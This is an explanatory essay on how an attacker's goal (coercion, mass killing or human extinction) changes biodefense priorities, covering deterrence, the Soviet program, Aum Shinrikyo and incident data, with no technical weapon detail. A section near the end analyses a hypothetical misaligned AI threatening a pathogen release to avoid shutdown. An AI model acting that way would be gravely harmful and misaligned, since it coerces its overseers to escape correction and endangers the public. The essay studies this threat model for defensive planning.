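# How attacker goals of coercion, mass casualties or human extinction change biodefense priorities

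## What biodefense protects and what attackers may want

Biodefense is the effort to prevent harmful biological events, spot them early, limit the damage and recover. The U.S. government's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The *Frequently Asked Questions* page of ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, extends the term to harm to animals, plants and the environment. It lists activities as varied as disease surveillance, arms control, laboratory safety and developing medicines.

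Deliberate attacks differ from other biological threats because the attacker has a goal that a defender could frustrate. Planners for natural outbreaks, such as a flu virus that jumps from birds to people, can mostly ask how many people would fall ill and how fast. For an attack, they also have to ask what the attacker would count as success, and the answer may change which defenses are worth paying for.

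Defenders' aims also differ. The US Army wants to be able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035, according to Tucker (2026), in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*. A health ministry would instead measure success by lives saved, and a power grid operator by whether enough technicians come to work.

Biodefense uses roughly the same tools for all of them. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, lists vaccines and other drugs, early warning systems and physical protection, and notes that most defenses work only against particular agents. At the time, a new biodefense vaccine cost $300 million to $400 million and typically took eight to ten years to develop. The US military had spent more than $250 million over six years on vaccinating its forces against anthrax, but by January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million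 service members had finished the course. Vaccine development has since become much faster, but Covid-19 vaccines still reached rich countries only a year into the pandemic (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023, *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*). Physical protection doesn't have to be developed for each agent, because a good filter stops a particle whether or not anyone has identified what is in it.

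### Contagious and non-contagious agents

For most of its history, biodefense concentrated on agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax. The harm from these agents is limited to people exposed to the released material. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) reports that an accidental anthrax release from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 64 people, and that anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five and infected seventeen others. Covid-19, by contrast, has caused at least 7 million reported deaths, nearly all of them among people far from wherever it began.

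Epidemiologists express the difference with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If an event infects N people at the start and R is zero, as it very nearly is for anthrax, the total stays at N. If R is between zero and one, each round of infection is smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out after infecting about N/(1 − R) people in total, or 2N when R is 0.5. If R is above one, each round is larger than the last, and the size of the first group soon matters little. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.79 for the original Covid-19 virus. At that rate, with nothing to slow the spread, a single case leads to about 28,600 new cases in the tenth round.

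Epidemics slow down as people gain immunity or change their behavior, but they can infect many people first. The Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its first sequencing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, distinguishes biological agents from other weapons of mass destruction by their ability to copy themselves, and warns that a small release can therefore grow into a worldwide calamity. This is true of contagious agents but not of anthrax, which multiplies inside its victims but rarely spreads from one person to another. Discussions of "bioweapons" often become confused because they treat the two kinds of agent as the same.

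Mirror bacteria, a hypothetical threat, fit neither description well. Many of the molecules of life could exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, and all known organisms use right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Most immune systems, in animals and possibly in plants, might fail to recognize them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then head of biosecurity at the funder Open Philanthropy, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that such an organism could persist in soil, trees and animals, so a person might catch it from outdoor air even while avoiding other people. Snyder-Beattie put the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% but probably not more than 80%. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and most of the scientists who once hoped to build one now argue against it.

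### Three goals and their success conditions

An attacker's success condition is whatever must happen for that attacker to have got what it wanted.

Coercion is the use of a threat or a limited attack to make a government or population give way. It succeeds when the target makes a concession, such as withdrawing troops or abandoning a policy, even if no one has died. Deaths matter to the coercer only as pressure, so an attack that kills thousands fails if it wins no concession. Of the three goals, only coercion requires the attacker to communicate, because the target has to know what is being demanded.

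A coercer can apply pressure without killing anyone. In January 2026 Sherwood-Randall and colleagues collected more than forty worst-case scenarios from scientists, security officials and biosecurity specialists. They scored a shortlist on economic, environmental, political and geopolitical harm as well as casualties. In several scenarios, the mass panic and loss of trust in institutions bore little relation to the number of people hurt. Assessments that count only casualties would rank those scenarios near the bottom, even though they might be among a coercer's top choices.

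A mass-casualty attack is meant to kill as many people as possible. The attacker makes no further demand, so there is nothing to negotiate over. No particular death toll marks complete success, so both the attack and the defense can succeed by degrees, and every life saved makes the attack less successful.

A disabling attack is meant to leave humanity unable to organize, resist or recover, whether or not everyone dies. Extinction would do this, but a much smaller death toll might too if it fell on the people who keep societies running. Gopal and colleagues argue that a society collapses once too many of those workers die or refuse to work, and that fear alone could empty workplaces even if the risk of infection were low. Humanity could also suffer a very high death toll and still be able to act. Estimates of the Black Death's toll range from a quarter to about half of Europeans, and European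 societies recovered. It is unclear how far this should reassure us, because fourteenth-century villages did not depend on a power grid.

People most often associate the goal of human extinction with a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Humans have held this goal too. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) names Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, as a group that sought biological weapons to cause human extinction.

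The three success conditions differ in kind. Coercion depends on a decision that somebody makes, mass killing on the number of deaths, and extinction on a threshold below which human society stops working. A defense could therefore do very well against one goal and poorly against another. A stockpile that halves the deaths in an attack does a great deal against a mass killer, but it helps against a coercer only if the government then feels able to refuse.

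### Goals are not actors, and goals are not outcomes

Coercion, mass casualties and human extinction do not correspond neatly to states, terrorists and AI systems. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues distinguish states, organized groups such as large terrorist or criminal organizations, and skilled individuals or small cells. They add a fourth category, the accidental actor, who has no hostile goal but could still start a pandemic. These categories mostly describe actors' capabilities and give much less information about their goals.

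The Soviet Union invested heavily in smallpox, although a purely calculating government would presumably avoid any weapon it could not control. A contagious weapon can cause blowback, which is harm to the side that used it, and Koblentz counts the risk of infecting friendly forces among the main drawbacks of biological weapons. An AI system might also defy its stereotype and only threaten an attack, to stop people from shutting it down; 80,000 Hours raises this possibility and calls it speculative.

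Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think people have been protected so far because the ability and the desire to use biological weapons have rarely gone together. States that could make these weapons have largely declined to use them, for fear of disgrace or blowback, while those with fewer inhibitions lacked the means. They expect AI and cheaper biotechnology to weaken this pattern by giving more people the means. If they are right, inferring attackers' goals from who they are will become even less reliable.

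Outcomes are no better as a guide to what attackers want. In records of Japanese biological attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War, Millett and Snyder-Beattie found an average of 330 casualties per attack, but one attack set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The records are sparse and sometimes disputed, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the worst attack's toll was about a hundred times the average, and that gap need not reflect any difference in what the attackers wanted.

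*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which a government attacks one robotics company, and a second one, in desperation, releases a lethal disease and keeps the vaccine to itself, partly as a bargaining chip for its employees' safety. The bargaining fails and most humans die within months. The scenario shows how an attempt at coercion can end in the result that a disabling attacker would have wanted, though it is not evidence of how likely that is.

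Attackers can also do less harm than they intend. Aum Shinrikyo wanted extinction, but its biological program failed. In a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. Their severity scale has six steps, from "incidents" with at most tens of deaths, through "global catastrophic risk" at around 100 million, to extinction. The scale classifies events by outcome, and an attacker with any of the three goals could cause an outcome at almost any step.

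### Deterrence

A defense can also prevent an attack by deterring the attacker. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, while deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to achieve its aim. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider both insufficient for biology, where it may take a long time to establish who was responsible. They propose a third approach, "deterrence by resilience", in which a society that limits the damage and recovers quickly gives an attacker less reason to try. This looks more like a broad form of denial, since it also relies on the attacker concluding that an attack would not be worthwhile.

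Deterrence by denial depends more directly on the attacker's goal than deterrence by punishment does, because a defender has to know the goal to put it out of reach. Snyder-Beattie suggested to 80,000 Hours that protective measures could make biological weapons less appealing even to future AI systems. That seems plausible for a system that weighs its chances of success, but these measures would do less to deter an attacker who counts any number of deaths as a success.

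### Four things to protect

During Covid-19, governments exempted a broad class of essential workers from stay-at-home orders, about 55 million people in the United States. A smaller group within that class, the vital workers, must leave home to maintain food, water, power and basic order. (Some authors, including Gopal and colleagues, use "essential" for only this smaller group.) The usual proposal for protecting vital workers is to stockpile elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters.

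Engineers rate such equipment by its protection factor, which is the concentration of particles outside a mask or room divided by the concentration inside. A mask with a factor of 100 keeps out 99% of particles, which is about what Snyder-Beattie claims for an elastomeric respirator.

Continuity of industry means keeping power, water, food, transport and key manufacturing running through a catastrophe. This requires healthy workers, but they are not enough, since even a fully staffed water plant stops when its treatment chemicals run out.

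Protecting the general population means lowering the chance that an ordinary person falls ill or dies, at home as well as at work. Vaccines and drugs help, as does biohardening, which uses filtration, ultraviolet light or disinfectant vapor to make buildings resistant to pathogens. Because the population is so large, small differences in cost per person determine what a government can afford.

A refuge isolates its occupants well enough for them to survive a catastrophe that kills most people outside. It could be a sealed building or an entire country; PHCC, a New Zealand public-health center, notes that island nations were relatively successful at controlling their borders during Covid-19. A refuge doesn't help the people outside it, at least until its occupants can come out.

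All four compete for the same money, factory capacity and political attention, so a government that buys more of one will usually buy less of another. How should the priority of each change with the attacker's goal? Governments have to make most of that choice years ahead, because nobody can stockpile respirators or build a refuge in the week after an attack.

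## Attackers who want to coerce

A coercer promises to stop the harm, or never start it, if the target gives in. For the threat to work, the target must understand the demand, believe that an attack is likely if it refuses and much less likely if it complies, and consider the attack worse than the concession.

These conditions fit into one line of arithmetic. Call the chance of an attack after a refusal r, the chance after a concession g, the harm from an attack H and the cost of conceding C, with H and C in the same units. A government that compares expected costs gives way only if

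(r − g) × H > C

Suppose a government puts the chance of an attack at 30% if it refuses a coercer's demand and 10% if it concedes. An attack would do 100 units of harm, and conceding would do 10. Conceding avoids 20 units of expected harm, so the government concedes. Now suppose it distrusts the coercer and puts the chance of an attack after a concession at 25%. Conceding then avoids only 5 units, so the government refuses, although the weapon is as frightening as before. Besides a frightening weapon, the coercer needs the government to believe that conceding will reduce the chance of an attack by enough to outweigh the harm of conceding. Real governments don't decide quite like this, and some would refuse on principle to avoid inviting the next blackmailer, which amounts to setting C, the harm from conceding, very high.

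### Needs that conflict

A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by testing one, but a biological threat is harder to prove without weakening it, because the target can use any convincing evidence to work out what to prepare for. Koblentz considers the reliance on surprise a critical weakness of biological weapons, because a defender with good intelligence can stockpile treatments, distribute masks and watch for the first cases. The political scientist Robert Pape, whom Koblentz cites, concludes more generally that military strategies relying on surprise "have no coercive value", since nobody can use them to threaten a target with defeat.

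The coercer also has to be able to withhold further harm. With an agent that does not spread between people, the coercer can in principle stop after one attack and offer not to carry out a second. Once a contagious agent has been released, the coercer cannot stop it from spreading, so the target has little reason to concede anything in return for a promise of restraint. The coercer might still have a vaccine to trade, like the robotics company in the fictional scenario described earlier, but that bargain failed.

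Attackers who want to coerce must also decide whether to identify themselves. The target has to believe whoever sends the demand, but a state that identifies itself invites retaliation. A state that stays hidden avoids retaliation for as long as investigators cannot trace the attack, but it can't collect a concession in its own name. Aum Shinrikyo released biological material in Japan about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and according to Koblentz the releases remained undetected until the cult's leaders stood trial years later. The cult had used harmless material by mistake, and because nobody noticed the attacks, they put no pressure on anyone.

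Hidden attacks suit an attacker who only wants a rival to be poorer, sicker or distracted. This is a borderline case of coercion, since the rival may give way in a later dispute without knowing who weakened it. Koblentz also describes "catalytic war", in which a third party secretly provokes two others into fighting, for instance by attacking American forces in the Middle East and making another state look responsible.

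No single attack can meet all these needs, because an attacker who stays hidden keeps the surprise but can't bargain for a concession. A coercer who wants a concession has to give up some surprise and anonymity, and has good reason to avoid contagious agents.

### What the weapons can do for a state

Thomas Schelling, a founder of modern deterrence theory, called biological weapons "ridiculous weapons" that nobody would want even if the other side had them. When the US government renounced its own in 1969, it cited their unpredictable effects and lack of military use. Koblentz thinks people have read too much into that decision. American officials had also concluded that the weapons were powerful and accessible enough to be dangerous in other countries' hands, and the United States had nuclear and conventional forces that could already do most of what biological weapons might do. A weaker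 state could reason differently. The number of states suspected of developing biological weapons rose from four in 1972 to thirteen by the early 2000s.

Koblentz sees little use for biological weapons in a fast-moving battle, because they act slowly and depend on the weather. They could be more useful for disrupting an army's bases and supply lines, or for coercing a government by harming its civilians or agriculture. Koblentz expects dread of disease to magnify the effect of even a small attack.

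Few coercers would find this attractive, though. States content with their position risk losing allies, and nationalist or ideological terrorist groups risk losing the public support they want. Koblentz therefore expects most of the interest to come from deeply dissatisfied states, which plan to use force anyway and care less about treaties, and from religious extremists, who mostly aren't seeking concessions.

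Glenn Cross and Seth Carus are more skeptical about the weapons' value, even to dissatisfied states. In an October 2025 article summarized by the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore (CGSR, 2026), they argue that states have struggled to find effective military uses for biological weapons, that association with them damages states politically, and that fears of a near-term arms race are overstated. Koblentz infers the weapons' usefulness partly from what states built and the doctrines they wrote. That inference depends on governments building only what they have a use for, and the Soviet case suggests that they don't.

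### Why an untested weapon deters badly

Deterrence is coercion that aims to prevent an action by threatening harm. The political scientist Susan Martin predicted that biological weapons would allow even small states to deter great powers. She thought more states would be able to do this with biological weapons than with nuclear weapons, because biological weapons are easier to acquire.

Koblentz replies that a strategic deterrent must be nearly certain to inflict unacceptable damage, and biological weapons are not. Experts can predict what a nuclear explosion would do at a given distance because they understand the physics well and have data from decades of tests. The effects of a biological attack are delayed and variable, and no government can test them realistically without experimenting on large numbers of people. A state striking back during a war also can't wait for favorable conditions.

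Defenses add to an attacker's doubt about what a biological weapon will achieve. Nothing protects a city from a nuclear blast, but a government can reduce the effects of a biological attack by acting before or after it. Koblentz argues that these defenses need not be in place all the time, because their availability may be enough to stop an adversary from counting on its weapon. In December 2002, before invading Iraq, the United States announced that it would vaccinate nearly a million soldiers, health officials and medical workers against smallpox. By late 2003 it had vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and military health staff, but fewer than 40,000 civilians against a goal of 440,000. An adversary would have had good reason to doubt that smallpox could stop the American army, but much less reason to doubt that it could harm an American city, and cities are usually the better target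 for coercion.

This kind of deterrence has failed at least twice because the other side did not know about the threat. North Korea reportedly behaved aggressively in the late 1960s because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully, and North Korea's leaders then moderated their behavior. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a hidden reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Its commanders had authority to launch them if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Israel and the United States learned of this policy only in 1995, from Iraqi officials, so it could not have influenced either country during the war.

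Koblentz's standard of near certainty may be too strict for blackmail. A superpower deterring another superpower needs to be sure of its retaliation, but a blackmailer may only need to create enough doubt. For example, a government might believe that a threat has a 5% chance of being real and that the coercer would reliably stop if it conceded. If a real attack would cause 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from refusing is 50 units, compared with 10 from conceding. Uncertainty helps the coercer in such a case, and contagious agents are the most likely to create it because their worst outcomes are far worse than their average ones. Koblentz's argument seems strongest for non-contagious agents and for threats between states that have time to prepare.

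### Blowback and the Soviet program

Contagious weapons ought to be unattractive to states because the disease could spread back to their own people. Andrew Snyder-Beattie told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that this was a strong argument that Russia or North Korea would never release one, but he cited the Soviet program as evidence against relying on it.

Snyder-Beattie recalled in an interview that the program involved tens of thousands of scientists in the 1970s and 1980s and perhaps up to 1% of the Soviet defense budget. These figures are from memory, so they give only a rough idea of the program's scale. Western governments did not know its scale at the time. Koblentz quotes a 1970 American report that called useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiling "nonexistent". When Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, British and American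 intelligence doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet facilities.

The spending on smallpox is the hardest part to reconcile with a fear of blowback, since the virus could have reached Soviet citizens as easily as anyone else. According to Snyder-Beattie, virus from a weapon test over open water did reach a fishing boat, and officials had to quarantine and vaccinate people when the boat returned. They contained the outbreak, and the program continued.

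Snyder-Beattie thinks Soviet planners saw these as second-strike weapons, for use after a nuclear exchange. A country that had just lost its cities would have less to fear from an epidemic spreading back to it. The scholar John Steinbruner suggested that planners might have hoped to weaken Western European cities enough for an army to occupy them, although the occupying soldiers would have had to live among the sick. Both accounts are partly guesses about what Soviet officials were thinking.

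A secret second-strike weapon makes little sense as a deterrent, because an enemy cannot fear retaliation it has never heard of. The weapon could serve for revenge or for an advantage after the war, but neither purpose requires the enemy to give in.

A better explanation may be that the program came to serve its own scientists. Snyder-Beattie described a culture in which they competed to invent the nastiest weapons and wanted funding for their field, whether or not anyone had a strategic use for the results. Secrecy protected them, and many employees of a large plague institute believed they were working to reduce the risk of plague while an inner circle used their findings for weapons.

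In May 1990, Koblentz writes, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded to American and British pressure by issuing a secret decree ordering a halt to research, development and testing at Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organization that developed and produced biological weapons. Its head, General Yury Kalinin, inserted a loophole that allowed funding to continue, then withheld the decree from the institutes' directors. The main result was that the work was better hidden from civilians in the Kremlin. Wiblin recalled hearing that someone had warned Gorbachev of a coup if he closed the program, but Snyder-Beattie could not confirm this. Jack Matlock, then the US ambassador in Moscow, thought that the people at the top "probably did not know everything".

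Other countries had milder versions of the same problem. CIA scientists kept a small stock of toxins after President Nixon ordered all such agents destroyed, and a congressional investigation exposed the stock only in 1975. The managers of South Africa's program misled Presidents F.W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela about its offensive purpose.

The risk of blowback did not stop the Soviet Union from building contagious weapons. It may have helped to prevent their use, but fear of nuclear retaliation would explain that equally well. Whichever explanation is right, defenders still have reason to prepare for such weapons. A weapon that no sensible leader would use can still escape from a test, as one did in the test over open water, and officials who hide their work from their own government may be less cautious than it is.

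### What the US government says about Russia and North Korea

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, published its annual threat assessment in March 2026. It judges that most states with chemical or biological weapons programs developed the weapons for tactical uses such as targeted killings and special operations. In recent years, some have also pursued or expanded large-scale capabilities for the battlefield. States with programs are working on ways to make attacks harder to detect, treat or trace. Such capabilities would suit an attacker who wants to deny responsibility better than one who makes a public demand.

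ODNI believes that China, North Korea and Russia probably retain the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. All three have pursued contagious agents in the past, and North Korea still does, which makes it the hardest case for the view that fear of blowback restrains states. Russian scientists continue to develop new chemical and biological capabilities, and the Russian military has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. ODNI still expects that Moscow will probably keep to the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unless the war changes significantly.

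The State Department's report on compliance with arms control treaties (2025) found that North Korea and Russia have offensive biological programs and are violating the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans them. North Korea has a dedicated, national-level program and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program, in the department's words, and was still renovating a military virology institute at Sergiyev Posad in 2024. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense newsletter from George Mason University, describes the construction of a new maximum-containment laboratory at a Russian military virology site that has worked on Ebola, Marburg and smallpox. The site is probably the one at Sergiyev Posad.

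A laboratory of that kind can serve defensive research as well as weapons, and none of these documents shows what Russian or North Korean leaders intend. American assessments have also been badly wrong in both directions. Koblentz recounts that the United States missed Iraq's main production plant before the 1991 war, and believed before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had an active program larger than the one of 1991. Investigators later disputed the strongest evidence for that belief. The Pandora Report complains that Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, dismantled the government's National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center. If these weapons depend on surprise, losing analysts who might give warning weakens the defense against them.

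### Denial and its critics

If threats of punishment work poorly against a hidden attacker, the alternative is to make the attack fail, an approach called deterrence by denial. An article in the defense and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks urges the Pentagon to help ensure that biological attacks meant for mass effect would be futile. It notes that deterrence by denial has been in the background of American policy for decades, although nobody formally set it out. The article also argues that Covid-19 revealed the components of a system that could recognize and stop future outbreaks, even if the government used them imperfectly.

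Denial has clear advantages against a coercer. The defender doesn't need to know who is behind the threat, or to persuade anyone that it would retaliate. The same preparations also help if deterrence fails, or if an outbreak turns out to be natural. And since the owner of an untested weapon already doubts that it will work, modest defenses might add enough doubt to change the owner's mind.

In March 2026 the National Defense University's Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2026) published a study, sponsored by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, on how to deter biological attacks. Drawing on expert interviews and roundtable discussions, the center argued that deterrence requires many federal agencies to coordinate. Tune (2026), in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, reports that more than 100 senior leaders attended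 the launch, where Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence and for chemical and biological defense policy, gave the keynote.

In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, a commentary on the new framework, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) call denial a cornerstone of defense but "by itself insufficient". They point out that states can hide weapons work inside legitimate science, that an attack's effects may be delayed or ambiguous, and that investigators may struggle to identify the attacker. They also cite the growing range of possible threats, a particular problem for denial that relies on vaccines and drugs.

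Defense can also cost more than attack. Koblentz cites an American estimate of $100–200 million for Iraq's entire biological program, which is less than the US military spent on its unfinished anthrax vaccinations. The comparison is crude, but a defender who has to match each new agent with a new drug will not keep up. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that biological defense does not have to be at this disadvantage. Nuclear weapons get through however much the defender spends, but some protections against pathogens are simple and perhaps surprisingly affordable, and could at least help until more expensive ones are ready.

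Filters and masks weaken the cost objection, but two others remain. First, an attacker who fails against a good defense loses only that attempt, and can try again or find a less protected target. Second, an assassination with a toxin can intimidate a government's critics without threatening the public. If ODNI is right that states mostly want biological and chemical weapons for targeted killings and other small operations, a defense designed to protect whole populations may not hinder them at all.

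Large defensive programs can also alarm other states. Offensive and defensive research look alike from the outside, and ODNI believes that adversaries keep their biological weapons programs partly because they think the United States and its allies have such weapons too. Stockpiling masks is unlikely to worry other states, but secret research on dangerous pathogens might, even if it is done for defense.

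The critics make a good case against relying on denial alone, but a much weaker one against giving it the largest share of effort. Diplomacy, intelligence and the threat of punishment all work better against an identifiable state than against an unknown sender, so a government facing an anonymous demand may have little to rely on besides its defenses. Punishment is still useful against small, targeted attacks that defenses would miss, because a state's fear of exposure may be the main restraint on them.

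### An AI that threatens release to avoid shutdown

Wiblin raised a hypothetical case of biological blackmail by a misaligned AI. The AI announces that it has gone rogue, says it has biological weapons that could kill everyone, and demands that people leave it running. Wiblin suggested that the threat would give the AI a very strong negotiating position because it cannot catch a disease.

An AI cannot be infected, so it avoids the most obvious way a biological attack could backfire. But an epidemic could still shut it down if the people who provide its data centers with electricity, cooling and spare parts were unable to work. Its threat to release a pathogen becomes more credible once it has machines that can keep it running without human help.

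Threatening to punish an AI that faces shutdown would do almost nothing to deter it, because the worst people can do is switch it off, which they already plan to do. A state considering biological weapons has cities, allies and a future to lose, but the AI may believe it has nothing left to lose. That makes its threat more credible, though it doesn't explain what the AI would gain by carrying it out. Releasing a pathogen after the shutdown order would make sense only if the release could prevent the shutdown, or if the AI wanted a reputation for carrying out its threats, perhaps for the sake of other AI systems.

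The demand to leave an AI running is also unusual. People could comply by doing nothing, but they would have to keep complying for as long as the threat lasted, and the AI could use that time to become stronger. In the terms above, C would be very large and g would not be close to zero, because an AI that kept its weapon could still attack later. A government that understood this would have strong reasons to refuse, unless it thought that refusing meant near-certain extinction.

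Snyder-Beattie suggests that defenses might deter future AI systems from turning to biological weapons. If people can survive an attack, they can refuse the AI's demands and switch it off. If the AI can foresee this, it has less reason to acquire the weapon.

The second route depends on the AI knowing about the defenses. People can make them visible by publishing stockpile sizes and exercise results, and an AI system would probably find and weigh this information more reliably than a distracted human leader would. But a capable system would also learn where the defenses were thin. Visible protection also would not discourage an AI that expected to win by other means or was willing to gamble. Snyder-Beattie mentioned the possibility that a system might attack humanity even though it could not kill everyone, and plan on follow-up attacks, in which case it would no longer be bargaining.

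### What a defender has to deny

Coercion fails when the target can refuse, so a defender does not have to prevent every death. Rearranging the earlier inequality gives the level of harm at which a government starts to prefer conceding:

H > C ÷ (r − g)

With the first set of numbers, a 30% chance of attack after refusing and 10% after conceding, the threshold is 50 units. Defenses that cut the expected harm from 100 units to just under 50 would make refusal the better choice, even though an attack could still do great damage. For the distrustful government, which puts the chance of attack after conceding at 25%, the threshold rises to 200 units, so refusal is already the better choice without new defenses. Reminding officials that a coercer can threaten them again after they concede may therefore strengthen their resolve as much as a large stockpile would.

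In coercion, harm includes anything that would push a government to yield. If people empty the shops and demand a deal, the government may concede before many have fallen ill. Credible public information, steady food supplies and a functioning government all reduce this pressure, so an attacker who relies on panic gains less from a frightening announcement.

A demand with a short deadline works best on a government that can't tell whether the threat is real. If laboratories can identify an agent quickly, and hospitals and ordinary workplaces can protect people before anyone has identified it, officials have time to wait for better information and may discover that the coercer was bluffing.

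A hidden attacker who only wants to weaken a rival is harder to frustrate, because they make no demand that the defender can refuse. The defender has to recognize that an attack has happened, limit the damage, and ideally avoid blaming the wrong country.

Finally, the coercer has to learn that the attack would not work. Iraq's missiles influenced nobody in 1991 because they were secret, and secret defenses would not influence a coercer either. A government can announce that it has protective equipment for its cities and show in public exercises that it can distribute the equipment, without revealing which districts performed badly.

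## Attackers who want as many deaths as possible

Very few people are known to have sought mass death through disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention R.I.S.E., a group that hoped to protect nature by destroying most of humanity with biological weapons. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik advocated such weapons in his manifesto, though no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, only two non-state attackers are known to have tried to make and release airborne biological weapons. One was Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted mass death. The other sent the anthrax letters of 2001 and may have wanted to cause fear more than deaths.

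### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara founded the group in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Asahara first taught that his followers would avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

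Millett and Snyder-Beattie count Aum among the groups that wanted human extinction. Bleek's account suggests the cult's goal was slightly short of extinction, since members expected to survive the catastrophe. The cult also had pettier motives, and also targeted individual opponents and the headquarters of a rival religious group.

Aum had more money and expertise than most terrorist groups. The head of its biological program had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons and built its own facilities for them.

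Aum Shinrikyo began its biological work in 1990, dismantled the facilities that autumn because it expected a police raid, and started again in 1992. As far as anyone knows, none of its biological releases harmed anyone. Cult members who accidentally inhaled the material reported no ill effects. Bleek thinks that Aum most likely never had a harmful strain and would probably have failed at a later stage even with one. But he blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, and a future group might be more careful.

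Aum's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which used nerve gas, did kill 14 people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study based on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. He told reporters that the cult did better with chemicals than with bacteria because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Asahara suspected instead that Americans exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time on it.

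The cult remained violent despite repeated failures. After one release, neighbors complained of a foul smell and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Bleek concludes that a failed attack can be a warning of a more successful one.

### What the incident records show

*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) examined a database of 565 events involving non-state attackers between 1990 and 2020. The database includes plots and threats as well as attacks, and leaves out crimes with no ideological motive.

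| Type of agent | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The chemical events killed an average of 2.2 people each, compared with 0.15 for the biological events. Two-thirds of the biological events involved ricin, anthrax or botulinum toxin, none of which spreads readily from person to person.

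Other counts are lower still. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked Practitioners Why Attacks Are So Rare*, Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Tin and colleagues probably arrive at 19 deaths because they count many toxins as biological and include events that involved several kinds of agent. Their totals imply that they also counted four of the 19 deaths as chemical.

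Few of these attackers seem to have wanted mass death. Olvera's list of non-fatal incidents includes a Salmonella attack meant to influence a local election, a release of crop-eating flies in California and two attempts to send ricin by mail. McCann (2024), in *Outbreak*, compared attackers who pursued biological weapons between 1990 and 2016 with those who did not, and found that actor type and ideology best predicted who would pursue them. But an interest in biological weapons doesn't imply a wish to kill as many people as possible, and too few people have had both for statistical analysis.

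A record of small attacks can also give a false idea of how many deaths to expect. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism, which found that attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Among attacks that kill anyone, the chance that one kills at least N people is then roughly

1 ÷ √N

By this rule, about one fatal attack in 32 would kill 1,000 people or more. Attacks that kill ten times as many people are only about a third as frequent, so they account for about three times as many expected deaths. Most victims would die in a few extreme attacks, just as most Americans killed by terrorists died on September 11, 2001. Nobody knows whether the rule holds for attacks far larger than any on record.

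### A goal with no threshold

Every death adds to a mass killer's success, so even a partial defense deprives the attacker of something.

In the earlier example, a government would concede to a coercer if it expected more than 50 units of harm. Defenses that reduced the harm from 100 units to 70 would not help it refuse, but they would prevent 30% of the deaths in an attack by a mass killer. If the harm were already down to 45 units, the coercer would have failed, and reducing it to 15 would add little. The same reduction would save two-thirds of a mass killer's remaining victims.

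An attacker who wants as many deaths as possible would consider a huge death toll a success even if the government refused to yield and the survivors could still organize and recover.

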